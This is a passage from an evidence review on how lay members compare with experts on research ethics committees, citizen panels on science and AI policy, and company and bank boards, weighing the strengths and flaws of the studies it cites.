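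The job title probably contributes to this. American rules define a nonscientist by what the person is not, and a member told nothing more may well conclude that the role is to know less than everyone else. A clearer brief, such as judging what taking part in the study would be like, might give members more confidence to speak. That confidence wouldn't make them right, and Cargill's comparison doesn't show that the advisers gave better advice.

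### Where the recordings and interviews disagree

What lay members say matches the recordings on consent forms, but less so on other subjects. Klitzman cites a survey by Rothstein and Phuong in which unaffiliated members were less likely than doctors and nurses to list protecting confidentiality and privacy as very important to them. Yet at the meetings that Lidz and colleagues taped, community members who reviewed an application were more likely than other reviewers to focus on confidentiality.

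The two studies covered different people, so this may be a coincidence. Or community members may talk about confidentiality because it is one of the few parts of a protocol they feel able to judge. A plan to store names in a locked cabinet is easier to assess than a plan to adjust a dose. If that is the reason, researchers can't tell how much lay members care about a topic from how much they talk about it.

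Members' accounts of why they serve also vary. Sengupta reported that many of her interviewees joined to give research participants a voice, and some had seen a relative go through a trial. But Tumilty and colleagues mention a 1986 survey in which unaffiliated nonscientists ranked representing participants fairly low among their responsibilities. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members mainly offered a nonscientific view of the study and its consent form, and did not appear to represent the community.

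The recordings deserve more weight on who speaks and about what, since few people can remember accurately how much they said at a meeting. Interviews are more useful for explaining why someone stayed silent, because a recording doesn't show whether a silent member had no objection or had one and was afraid it was stupid. One long-serving IRB administrator, who was neither a scientist nor a doctor, told Klitzman that she sometimes had that fear.

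Both methods depend on who agrees to take part. Some English committees turned Morton down, and those that agreed did not allow recording. For *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs*, Klitzman and colleagues approached American boards that each review a study on behalf of many hospitals. The four largest commercial boards all refused. Boards that treat their lay members badly may be less willing to let a researcher watch, and then the published studies would be too favourable. Commercial boards also have clients to keep, so a lay member's position there could be quite different from that at a university.

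### Does lay membership change decisions?

The 38 studies that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed are fairly consistent about how committees behave. Several found that doctors and scientists dominated discussion, sometimes at the expense of other members. Lay members mostly concentrated on the consent form and relied heavily on the scientists' opinions about the rest of the protocol. That reliance is sensible if the scientists are competent and have no stake in the research, but it also means that lay members' votes on the science add little independent judgment in the sense of Condorcet's theorem.

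Suppose a board has four scientists and five lay members, and the lay members always follow the most senior scientist on technical questions. That scientist then controls six of the nine votes and can overrule the other three scientists, who would have had a majority on a board of only the four scientists. No study has shown that lay members defer this completely, but heavy deference to one person could make a mixed board worse at technical questions than a smaller board of experts.

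Hardly any research connects who sits on a committee with how good its decisions are. Tumilty and colleagues found few studies of how membership affects decisions, and none on the effect of including research participants' perspectives. A basic obstacle is that, according to the US health department's report *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness*, there are no validated measures of how well boards protect the people in studies.

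Tumilty and colleagues report that only a minority of studies found boards short of expertise in general, but many found that boards had trouble with unfamiliar or complicated subjects, such as neuroscience, data science and research on children. Boards that brought in outside experts found them helpful. Tumilty and colleagues also cite work suggesting that consulting an outside expert may help more than adding members, if many of the new members would stay silent.

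But this evidence also comes mostly from surveys and interviews. A board's statement that its expert was helpful is no more reliable than a lay member's statement that the consent form improved. The expert may have caught a dangerous dose, or may only have reassured everyone. Scientists who think their board needs more scientists have some interest in the outcome, as do lay members who ask for more lay seats.

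Researchers could test both claims by giving the same applications to several committees, some with lay members or outside specialists and some without. A few applications would contain deliberate flaws, such as an unsafe dose, a misleading consent form or an unexplained decision to exclude older people. If lay members help, committees that include them should catch more of the misleading forms and unfair exclusions. Specialists should help most with the dose. The cases would be artificial, but researchers would learn more about accuracy from them than from another survey of how members feel.

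### Do lay members stay lay?

Sengupta and Lo's interviewees had served for an average of 8.4 years. After that long, a member has probably read hundreds of applications and may know more about research than many people who work in a hospital. They are still lay under a definition based on qualifications and jobs, because committee service is neither, but they may no longer be lay enough to spot words that an ordinary patient wouldn't understand.

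The average probably overstates how long most people stay. On a committee with two lay seats, one person might hold the first for 16 years while eight people hold the second for two years each. A survey on any day in that period would find half of the lay members serving a 16-year term, although eight of the nine people who served left after two years. Klitzman's interviewees reported trouble keeping community members. The people who leave early may be those who felt most out of place, and a survey of current members will miss them.

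Some lay members who stay clearly learn the work. In an interview with the University of Utah about its IRB, a community member named George described how the board decides how many parents must consent to a child's participation and which regulatory category a placebo falls into. She wanted the studies to succeed and relied on other members to do their own reviews well. She sounds like a competent and friendly colleague, and less clearly like an outsider, though she may have had the same attitude on her first day.

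*EUPATI and Patients in Medicines Research and Development*, European guidance on including patients in ethics committees, also notes that patients may stop being "research-naïve" after some months, and that some people think this reduces the value of their input. Yet patients who know nothing about research can find it hard to join in when the committee discusses other ethical questions. A member who gains experience may therefore contribute more to these discussions while becoming worse at representing a first-time reader.

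A committee can get a newcomer's view and an experienced member's questions from different people. The guidance describes a second role for patients, who comment on an application before the meeting without joining the committee. A committee could ask someone new for each study and still keep its experienced lay members. Fixed terms are a cruder solution because they remove people just as they become able to question the scientists.

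The theory of Collins and Evans implies that lay members' technical questions should improve with service. The interviews and recordings can't test this, because each captured members at only one time. Hapeshi (2015) used Collins and Evans's categories to study members of National Health Service committees through a sorting exercise and ten interviews, and explored how their expertise differed from what the regulations describe. Comparing new and long-serving members would be a first step towards testing the prediction, though those who stayed may have asked better questions from the beginning.

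A larger problem than drift may be that many "lay" members were insiders before they joined. In *Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher, 2020), Brian Butcher, a retired professor of medicine, describes joining a Louisiana hospital's board as a community member representing the public. He had once worked at the same institution and had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, during 25 of which he also served on IRBs. One of Klitzman's interviewees had run an IRB's office. She later became that IRB's community member while she was office manager of a company whose studies it reviewed.

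People like Butcher can be very useful. He can judge an application in immunology, which most members of the public can't, and he is no longer on anyone's research staff. But he is a domain expert, so his good work on the board would be evidence for appointing independent experts. Tumilty and colleagues mention a UK study in which some members couldn't say clearly whether they were expert or lay.

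### Whom do lay members represent?

At the NIH, two-thirds of nonscientists and more than three-quarters of scientists agreed that nonscientists represent the community's views. Klitzman also cites a study by Emily Anderson of 16 unaffiliated nonscientists, who were unsure whom they represented.

Their backgrounds give some reason for doubt. Of the 32 people Sengupta and Lo interviewed, 23 had graduate or professional degrees, including six with doctorates, three lawyers and a dentist. One study that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed found lay and community members more diverse than the rest of the board, but boards in many studies were mostly white and some were mostly male, so this is a low standard.

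Belonging to a group doesn't guarantee knowledge of it either. One of Klitzman's interviewees described a board that had relied on an American Indian adviser for a study in Indian country and later found that the adviser knew little about research there. Another chair was pleased that clergy on the board had praised studies from the pulpit and helped find volunteers. Those members were using their ties to their communities to promote research they were supposed to judge on the community's behalf.

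*Identifying structures, processes, resources and needs of research ethics committees in Egypt* also distinguishes being lay from representing a community. It describes a community representative as someone from the population under study who is neither a scientist nor a professional. Someone still has to decide which community to represent. For a trial of a diabetes drug, it could be people with diabetes, the hospital's neighbours, or the poorer patients who are most likely to need the payment.

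CARE-Q (2025), a project on the quality of ethics review, describes the University of Utah's Panel C, an IRB panel of unaffiliated nonscientists from the state's diverse communities. They evaluate studies that raise particular concerns for those communities and suggest clearer consent forms and recruitment materials. Members of such a panel are less likely to be outnumbered by doctors, though they would still need someone to explain the medical risks. Like the advisers in Cargill's study, they also have an explicit subject to be expert in.

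More lay seats would also make a committee more likely to hear a minority view. Suppose 30 per cent of the public thinks a certain risk to children is unacceptable. A lay member picked at random has a 30 per cent chance of sharing that view. With five lay members, the chance that at least one shares it is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7^5), and with ten it is 97 per cent. This calculation assumes random selection, but the boards Klitzman studied often found their community members by word of mouth.

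## Evaluations of citizen panels on science and technology

Organisers of citizen panels recruit members by sending out invitations at random. Most people who are invited decline.

### From the invitation to the report

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a panel on AI policy for French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the members were chosen. The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire, and 177 of those were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers by lot, adjusting each person's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the region's population in age, sex, education and political views.

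The adjustment reduced the share of university graduates from 49 per cent of the volunteers to 38 per cent of the panel. It can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as curiosity about technology, and only 2.5 per cent of the people invited had volunteered. Liverpool held a similar assembly in March 2025 and tried to include people who had never heard of AI. Beckett and Fryer-Smith (2025), in *Residents’ Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation*, report that only five such people responded and four later declined.

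The Swiss panel met over two weekends. On the first day, an EPFL professor explained how AI works, and two members of the national parliament discussed regulation. On the second day, the members questioned experts and listed the issues that mattered to them, and on the third they narrowed the list to five. On the last day, they drafted about 20 proposals, debated them and settled disputed points by vote. Someone edited the text on a large screen that everyone could see.

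A citizen panel's report may contain factual findings, choices between values, and questions that nobody asked the panel to consider. Researchers can check the factual findings, but not whether the Swiss panel was right to want a federal office for AI.

### Checking what citizens wrote in Oregon

The best factual checks of citizen panels come from Oregon, where voters decide some laws directly through ballot measures. In the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of about 20 voters spends four or five days on one measure. The panelists question the campaigns on both sides and write a one-page statement, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every voter.

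Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, checked every sentence in the statements from nine reviews, including trials of the method in Colorado and Arizona. They compared each one with the text of the measure, the evidence the panel had heard and other public sources. On average, 98 per cent of sentences had no error, and five of the nine statements had no errors.

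The mistakes were mostly about what a measure would do. One panel wrote that the state lottery would get 25 cents of every dollar of casino revenue, when the measure set the share at 20. The lowest score, 91 per cent, went to an Oregon panel on labels for genetically modified food. That panel wrongly stated that the measure would require labels on unmodified food. It also listed as a finding that sellers should label modified salmon, which is a policy opinion.

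These impressive scores don't show that lay people can assess science unaided. In 2014, when five of the nine reviews took place, the organisers gave panels a list of claims, mostly written by the campaigns, which the members ranked and edited. The campaigns therefore deserve some of the credit for accuracy. The scores also don't measure omissions. Panels sometimes rejected a claim because of a statistical error or biased wording before anyone could correct it, even when voters needed the information in it.

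Most of the 2014 panels also had no neutral experts. In earlier years, such experts had confirmed or debunked the campaigns' claims, and sometimes told the panel that nobody could predict a measure's effects precisely. The share of members who felt they had definitely learned enough to decide fell from 90 per cent in 2010 to 71 per cent in 2014. Gastil and colleagues suggest that the subjects had become harder and that members struggled to settle disputes between the campaigns without a neutral witness.

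A difficult subject doesn't have to lead to mistakes, since a Colorado panel studied food labels in the same year and made no errors. The Oregon panel was short of time, and the facilitators running its discussions made mistakes that left members unsure what they were voting on.

### What voters learned

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on whether voters learn from panels' statements, covering 13 reviews in five states. The experiments gave some voters the panel's statement to read, then tested 10,872 people on 82 factual claims. Among voters who hadn't seen the statement, 44 per cent of answers were correct. Reading it raised this by 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

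Part of that gain comes from reading anything about the measure. Voters who read the panel's statement got 50 per cent right, compared with 44 per cent for those who read the state's official guide. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally.

Reading the statement made voters significantly more accurate on 33 of the 69 claims with enough answers to analyse separately, and significantly less accurate on three. Chance alone would produce one or two significant declines in accuracy in that many tests, and none of the three remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

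Readers seem to have learned from the content of the panel's statement without simply copying the panel. In a 2014 experiment on a plan to change Oregon's primary elections, 56 per cent of voters who hadn't seen the statement intended to vote for the plan, compared with 44 per cent of those who had. Revealing in the statement that the panel had opposed the plan by 14 votes to 5 made no significant difference. But in the real election, only 36 per cent of Oregon voters read any of the panels' statements.

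### Two panels, two answers

The food label reviews also show how much a panel's verdict can depend on its members. Oregon and Colorado considered very similar measures within three weeks of each other, and some of the same campaigners addressed both panels. Oregon's panel voted 11 to 9 against labels, while Colorado's voted 11 to 9 in favour.

If well-informed voters were evenly divided, two random panels of 20 would reach opposite majorities about a third of the time. A narrow vote is therefore weak evidence of what the public would choose if it had studied the question. The arguments a panel selects may be more useful to a decision-maker than its vote.

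Two English panels, known as citizens' juries, dealt with a clearer choice between values. In February 2019 they considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) is a study of the juries, which met for five days in Manchester and Coventry and had 18 members each. The organisers advertised for volunteers, mostly on a job website, and chose a group that roughly matched the English population.

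The jurors chose between three imaginary systems. One was more accurate than human experts but gave no explanation, another matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and the third was less accurate but explained its reasoning fully. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| Use of the system | Most accurate, no explanation | Expert accuracy, partial explanation | Least accurate, full explanation |
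|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 92% | 6% | 3% |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 25% | 56% | 19% |
| Dealing with offenders | 22% | 36% | 42% |

In the medical cases, jurors mainly wanted the treatment to work. One compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and they doubted that a job always had one best candidate. In the criminal case, they thought an explanation might help an offender to change and would let people challenge decisions based on biased data.

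These are sensible reasons, but the witnesses may have influenced the result. For the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and from someone who supported stroke patients. For the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or a former prisoner. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two kinds of case harder to compare.

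The juries also differed from each other, although both heard the same evidence and had the same facilitators. On job applicants, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. With groups this small, the difference could come from who was on each jury or how the discussion went.

Jurors relied on the organisers' assumption that systems with better explanations are less accurate, and on accuracy figures the organisers had invented. Sometimes a simple system that people can understand is just as accurate as a complex one. The juries' votes are therefore useful to a hospital only after an expert has established that it has to choose between accuracy and explanation.

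### Questions nobody had asked

The English jurors also raised problems beyond the choice they were asked to make. They asked who would be responsible if an automated diagnosis killed a patient, and worried that doctors who relied on the system would lose their skills. Some noticed that data on kidney transplants come only from people well enough to have had one, so a system trained on those data might serve sicker patients badly. This is a serious technical point, and although a witness may have mentioned it first, the jurors evidently understood why it mattered.

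Before the Swiss panel met, the organisers sent out a questionnaire that asked about hacking, false information, privacy, uncontrollable systems, job losses and bias. The panel discussed several of these, but it also worried that people would become dependent on AI and see less of one another, so it proposed more money for sports clubs, theatre and scouts. This is arguably not AI policy, but an opinion poll limited to the organisers' list would have missed the concern.

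### The Cambridge board and recombinant DNA

A board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, faced a harder task than any of these panels, because it had to advise whether a new kind of research was safe enough to allow. In 1976 Harvard disclosed plans for a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join DNA from different organisms and usually put the result into bacteria. Some people feared that altered bacteria would escape in waste or on workers and cause disease. *One city's concern*, a press report from February 1977, describes violent disagreement among Harvard scientists about the hazards.

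The city council held two crowded hearings that summer. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required the two strictest of four containment levels, P3 and P4. It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* adds that the council later extended the moratorium by three months.

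City officials appointed the board's members instead of drawing them by lot. According to *One city's concern*, they included a doctor, a secretary, an engineer, an urban planning academic, a former mayor of the city, and several local activists. None worked in molecular biology, though the doctor presumably knew more about infection than the others. The board could ask for the plans of P3 laboratories, seek advice from federal, state and city officials, and take questions from residents. It therefore did not have to rely on what the universities chose to present.

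In January 1977 the board recommended that research go ahead in P3 laboratories under National Institutes of Health guidelines, with extra safeguards. Laboratories would have to test altered organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and check whether any had survived in their workers. Each university's safety committee would need a member from the community. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the council turned the recommendations into law.

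The board had taken many of these safeguards from other groups' reports on the research. Its own contribution was mainly to decide which precautions the city should insist on when the experts disagreed. A delay of some months was a minor loss compared with an epidemic, so even a small chance of harm could justify it. Once the board had safeguards it trusted, a permanent ban would have been a much greater loss than the delay.

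The biologist George Wald opposed the research and Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department, supported it, but both told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Wald said it had "exercised sober judgement", and his praise carries more weight because the board had not recommended what he wanted. Two professors' opinions are not an evaluation, however, and both men were judging how carefully the board had worked rather than whether it had estimated the danger correctly.

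The feared epidemics never came. In hindsight, the extra safeguards probably prevented little harm, and the board might have done as well by simply accepting the federal guidelines. But that doesn't make its caution a mistake, given what anyone knew in 1977.

The city also kept some of what the members had learned. A second citizens' group took over the monitoring, and *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three former board members advising it. Most panels disband after they report, and their members take their experience with them, as jurors do after a trial.

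### Who controls the briefing?

The Cambridge board could ask for documents, but most panels depend on the organisers to choose the witnesses and write the brief. This dependence is probably the most serious objection to citizen panels, and the Liverpool assembly shows how a panel can be misled without anyone intending it.

The members of one citizen panel had four days to write a charter on the use of data and AI in their region. The organisers deliberately presented the benefits first and planned to balance them later. The speakers on the first day came from the health service, the regional authority and the university, the organisations likely to sign the charter. On the second day, only half of the tables discussed harms in any depth. A session on risks followed on the third day, after many members had formed a favourable view.

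Before the assembly, some people the organisers consulted feared that members would reject algorithms and demand that humans make every decision. Beckett and Fryer-Smith credit the positive attitudes of the first day's speakers with preventing this. They also tracked the opinions of 28 members. Of the 22 who began with a view on AI's effect on society, 14 became more positive, three became more negative and five didn't change.

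The Swiss panel's members also became more favourable to AI. Learning that AI can help doctors is a good reason to think better of it, so a change of opinion doesn't prove that the briefing was slanted. But neither panel had a comparison group that heard about the harms first, so nobody can tell how much the order affected members' opinions.

Members' confidence isn't a good guide to what they have learned. By the end of the Liverpool panel, 40 of 52 members rated their knowledge of AI as high or very high, up from seven at the start. Of the 31 who were asked in the final survey to explain what AI was, only about seven gave a reasonable definition. People who can't define machine learning can still have a sound opinion about privacy, but they may find it hard to notice when a speaker exaggerates what the technology can do.

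Organisers often reply that members find the process fair. The Swiss members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and almost all members of the Oregon panels were satisfied that the staff were unbiased. These responses are good evidence against open pressure but much weaker evidence about omissions, because members can't object to the absence of a witness they have never heard of.

EPFL organised and helped to fund the Swiss panel, and one of its professors gave the main lecture. The panel proposed, among other things, lasting public funding for AI research, and suggested EPFL as one of the recipients. The members might have wanted this anyway, because 57 per cent of people in the earlier survey trusted universities to develop AI responsibly. But a university with less to gain would have been a better host.

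Outsiders can be much more suspicious of a panel's work than its members are. When researchers showed Oregon's food label statement to 110 voters who hadn't known about the reviews, only 22 per cent thought its main findings were neutral. Forty-nine per cent saw a bias against labels and 30 per cent a bias in favour. Since readers saw bias in both directions, some were probably reacting to facts they disliked.

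Independent checks are a better test for bias in briefings than satisfaction scores. For the English juries, three outside reviewers who knew the subject and had no stake in the result checked the scenarios, presentations and witness instructions for bias, yet the imbalance between patients and recruiters remained. Oregon lets both campaigns answer each other in front of the panel, which helps when a dispute has two organised sides. A more direct test would give several panels different briefings and measure how much their conclusions differed. Each briefing would need more than one panel, because the English juries disagreed even when they had the same briefing.

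### Facilitators and editors

Facilitators can also steer a panel towards a particular view. At least one in Liverpool encouraged the people at a table to be positive about AI. But doing without facilitators can be worse. When Oregon's organisers left some small groups to run themselves in 2014, dominant members took over the conversation, and the organisers brought the facilitators back. At another review that year, facilitators hurried participants through so many votes that the participants had little time to talk.

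Whoever edits the text also has considerable power. The Liverpool members wrote about 80 principles. The chair started combining them over lunch on the last day and eventually cut them to 22, which members then ranked. Some members didn't understand how the list had shrunk, and those at one table were frustrated after spending a long time on their wording. Beckett and Fryer-Smith nevertheless found that members thought the final charter of 11 principles broadly reflected their views. The Swiss method of editing on a shared screen is slower, but members are more likely to notice when a phrase they like is cut.

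### Does anyone act on the report?

Denmark timed its citizen panels to suit its parliament. The process began several months before lawmakers had to deal with an issue, according to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*. The Danish Board of Technology, which was a research arm of the parliament, developed the method. Perko (2025), in *The Danish Consensus Conference*, describes groups of 12 to 16 citizens who prepared over two weekends, then questioned witnesses at a public conference and wrote a report there that all of them could accept.

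After a 1987 Danish consensus conference on gene technology in industry and farming, parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. Lawmakers may already have been wary of such research, so the decision doesn't prove that the panel changed their minds. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) surveyed and interviewed members of parliament about the conferences' influence. He concluded that panels can help elected bodies assess technology but shouldn't replace them, and that panels are more likely to be effective in a country with a strong civil society. Other countries therefore have some reason to doubt that copying the format would produce the same results.

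Panels elsewhere have had mixed success, and sponsors who care enough to act on a panel's report often care what it says. The English juries informed official guidance on explaining AI decisions, but the regulator that helped to write the guidance had also helped to pay for the juries. Liverpool's organisers involved the charter's likely signatories from the start, which made them more willing to sign but also let them speak on the first day. Connected by Data's *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (2024) reports that panel members were surprised at how little interest the country's media took in them.

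Oregon's panels depend less on a sponsor's goodwill because their statements go straight to voters, but they do need donors. According to a summary from the Oregon Legislature, the commission that runs the reviews gets no money from the state's general fund and relies on a nonprofit organisation to raise its funds. Under Oregon Public Law's *ORS 250.149*, the commission must determine at least four months before each general election whether it can afford to hold any reviews.

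## Statistical studies of company boards

Companies publish accounts every year, their shares have a price, and they have to name their directors, so researchers can study whether companies with a certain kind of board do better financially than others. Juries, ethics committees and citizen panels rarely leave a record of how their decisions turned out.

Most of these studies compare outside directors with insiders, which tests the effect of independence. Fewer examine whether boards benefit from directors who have worked in the company's industry, which is closer to comparing experts with lay members.

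### Why comparing boards misleads

*Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research* (Atanasov and Black, 2015) searched 13,461 articles published between 2001 and 2011 and found 863 that tested whether some feature of a company's governance predicts its value or another outcome. Only a small minority of these had a convincing way to show that the governance caused the outcome.

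The main difficulty is that companies choose their directors. Troubled companies may appoint more outsiders, but thriving ones may find it easier to attract them, so the bias can go in either direction.

Studies can also miss a real effect of board composition when companies have already chosen the boards that suit them. Suppose a retailer earns most when 80 per cent of its directors are outsiders, a drug maker earns most at 50 per cent, and each has the board that suits it. If the two are equally profitable, comparing them will show no link between outsiders and profit, even though either company would earn less if it copied the other.

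Researchers can adjust for a company's size, age or debts, but not for things they can't measure, such as the quality of its managers. Comparing each company with itself over time removes permanent differences between companies. But boards change slowly, and a new chief executive may replace the directors and the strategy in the same year.

Assigning directors to companies at random would solve most of these problems, but none of the studies that Atanasov and Black collected did anything like this. The next best method is to study an outside event, usually a new law, that forces some companies, but not similar ones, to change their boards. Atanasov and Black found 75 studies of this kind.

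### A law that changed some boards

The 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley rule on independent audit committees forced some companies to find more outside directors, whether or not they wanted them, while others already complied. Duchin and colleagues used this difference to test their theory that outsiders help only where they can easily learn about the company.

They first estimated how many more outsiders the companies that had not met the new standard in 2000 added by 2005, compared with the rest. Then they checked whether that extra increase went with a change in performance. Suppose the companies that had to change raised their share of outsiders by 10 percentage points more than the rest, and their return on assets (profit as a share of everything a company owns) fell by 1 percentage point relative to the rest. Dividing the fall by the increase gives a loss of 0.1 percentage points in return on assets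 for each extra percentage point of outsiders.

Duchin and colleagues found that, on average, adding outside directors neither helped nor hurt company performance. Performance improved where information was easy to acquire and worsened where it was hard to acquire, as the theory predicts. They also found that companies choose their boards as if they understood this pattern.

To measure how hard a company is to learn about, Duchin and colleagues used financial analysts' published forecasts of its earnings. A company counts as hard to learn about if few analysts follow it, if their average forecast is far from the true figure, or if their forecasts differ widely. Because large companies attract more analysts, they corrected the number of analysts for company size. They also averaged each company's rankings on the three measures to form an index.

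These measures capture how hard it is to predict a company's profits, which is different from how hard it is to understand its work. Dozens of analysts may follow a big chip maker and forecast its earnings accurately, though hardly any of them could check a chip design. A small chain of furniture shops that no analysts follow would be rated as having a high information cost, even though a new director could learn the business in a few weeks. A director who has to judge whether a product is safe may therefore face a high information cost at a company where the index shows a low one.

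Some outside directors are experts, such as a retired executive from a competitor, who may need only a few meetings to understand the company. If the theory is right, lay directors should find more companies hard to learn about than expert outsiders do, but the study didn't compare the two groups.

### Was it a fair experiment?

Companies that lacked an independent audit committee in 2000 had chosen to do without one, so the law did not affect companies at random, and those it affected may have differed from the rest in other ways. *The Trouble with Instruments* (Atanasov and Black, 2021) re-examines three of the apparently strongest studies based on legal changes for this problem, including the one by Duchin and colleagues.

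When Atanasov and Black compared only companies that had been similar before the law, failing to meet the standard no longer significantly predicted how many outsiders a company later added. Without that link, the second step can't reliably estimate the effect of outsiders. In the example above, the gap in added outsiders might shrink from 10 points to 1, give or take 2. The same fall in returns would then imply that outsiders do ten times as much damage as the 10-point gap implied or, if the true gap is slightly negative, that they do good.

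In all three studies, the two groups of companies had also been diverging before the law, either in their results or in other important traits. If the companies that later had to change were already doing increasingly worse than the others, that earlier trend may explain some of the decline after 2002. The references in *The Trouble with Instruments* list a reply that Duchin and colleagues posted in 2015 to an earlier version of the criticism, but Atanasov and Black kept their conclusion.

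Another problem is that Sarbanes-Oxley also brought new rules on auditors, financial disclosure and fraud. If these rules were a heavier burden for the companies that had to add outsiders, the study's estimate of the outside directors' effect could partly reflect the effect of the rules.

South Korea's 1999 reforms allow a cleaner test because they required changes to the boards of companies with assets above 2 trillion won, and companies just above that threshold should be much like those just below it. Black, Kim and Nasev (2020) applied several methods to Korean board reform and found no convincing evidence of a significant effect, apart from a change in sales growth. They also warn that the kind of method Duchin and colleagues used can show effects that aren't real.

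The information-cost theory is still plausible, but its best-known test is too weak to rely on much when deciding who should sit on a board.

### Directors who know the industry

*Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) provides evidence that expertise helps. It examines independent directors who had experience in the company's industry. Because these experts were all independent, the study is a better test of expertise than a comparison of outsiders with insiders.

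Companies whose audit committee included a director with industry experience did significantly less earnings management, which means adjusting the accounts to make profits look the way managers want. Chief executives were less overpaid when more members of the committee that sets executives' pay had industry experience, and their jobs depended more on performance when more of the whole board had it.

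Companies with more of these directors also got better returns when they bought businesses in other industries. This is surprising, since the directors' experience was in the buyer's industry, not the seller's. One possible reason is that they knew what else the company could do with the money, and so were harder to persuade that it had run out of good projects in its own industry.

Managers have a personal interest in the accounts and in executive pay, so these results suggest that industry experts can stand up to managers and don't just sympathise with them. A lay director may be equally willing to object to a strange figure in the accounts but less likely to recognise that it is strange.

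However, companies had chosen these directors too. A chief executive with nothing to hide has less reason to fear a director who would notice accounting tricks. Honest companies could therefore end up with more experts, and the study would find cleaner accounts even if the experts never looked at them.

### Scoring the boards of German banks

During the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, Harald Hau and Marcel Thum scored the supervisory boards of 29 German banks, each with assets of more than €40 billion. A German supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers but doesn't run the bank. *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) describes and updates the method.

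Each board member could earn one point on each of 14 questions about their background: three on education, six on finance and five on management. A bank's score was its board members' average. On average, banks with higher scores lost less in the crisis. Many public-sector banks scored badly. Hau and colleagues blame disastrous losses at three of them on their boards' poor grasp of complex financial products.

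The score measures more than expertise in banking. A retired car executive with a doctorate could earn up to eight of the 14 points without ever having worked in finance, and would still be a lay member of a bank's board. The average also doesn't show how knowledge is spread across a board. A board of ten with two members on 13 points and eight on 3 has the same average as a board where everyone has 5, but only the first has anyone who could question a trader closely.

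Ownership is another complication. State-owned banks may have lost more because of what their owners wanted them to do, and their boards may have scored lower because their owners appointed politicians. With only 29 banks, it is hard to separate the effect of the board from that of the owner.

Hau and colleagues also list about 16 later studies from other countries and report that the vast majority found a significant link between a board's competence and the bank's performance. Their detailed results are more mixed than this suggests:

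| Banks | Directors' background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 in Spain | Experience in finance | Higher returns and efficiency |
| 47 in Saudi Arabia | Experience in finance | Higher return on assets, unclear effect on market value |
| 20 in China | Experience in finance | Higher returns and efficiency |
| 20 in China | Education, or experience in management | Lower returns and efficiency |
| 28 in Ghana | Education | Higher returns |
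| 40 in India | Education | No clear effect |
| 32 in Portugal | Education | Lower return on assets, higher return on equity |

Experience in finance has a better record than general education or management experience, which supports appointing domain experts over people who are merely accomplished. One exception is Fernandes and Fich's study of 479 American banks, which found benefits from what the review calls internal financial experience, presumably gained at the bank itself, but no clear effect from external experience.

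Hau and colleagues admit that these correlations aren't direct evidence of cause, but they consider a causal link very plausible because they see no reason for successful banks to pay for competent boards that contribute nothing. But a well-run bank may find it easier to recruit competent directors, who don't want to be associated with a failure. Successful banks would then tend to have competent boards even if the managers were responsible for all of the success.

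### When bankers fill the board

*Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016) summarises John Almandoz and András Tilcsik's research on 1,307 American community banks (small banks with mostly local customers) between 1996 and 2012. Overall, they found no clear relationship between the proportion of directors with a banking background and a bank's chance of survival. But among banks that faced a lot of uncertainty, those with a higher proportion of bankers on their boards were more likely to fail.

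Almandoz and Tilcsik counted a bank as facing uncertainty if it was growing fast, lent to varied customers in unusual markets, or had intense local competition. They give three explanations for the failures, drawing on earlier research and interviews with people in the industry.

One proposed explanation is cognitive entrenchment. Long experience gives people habits that work well until conditions change, and experts who sit with other experts reinforce one another's habits. A director who has made construction loans for twenty years may keep approving them because they have always paid off. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition is reliable only where the patterns people learned still hold.

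Another is overconfidence. One chief executive told Almandoz and Tilcsik that bankers on a board tend to "reach for loans a little bit more", while other directors are more cautious. Expert directors often believed that almost any deal was possible. IESE Insight's *Listen to the non-experts* reports that the two researchers interviewed 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. It adds that people expect experts to know the answer. An expert may therefore hide a gap in their knowledge, whereas a doctor or lawyer on the same board could ask for a fuller explanation.

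The remaining explanation is deference. Directors from other professions may respect a group of experienced bankers so much that they stop objecting. The chief executive of a bank with only a few experts on its board said that nobody was afraid to raise a problem, because there was no "massive banking experience" to offend. Ethics committees have a similar problem when lay members defer to the scientists, but those scientists may be right, whereas the lay directors on these boards seem to have stopped objecting when the experts were most likely to be wrong.

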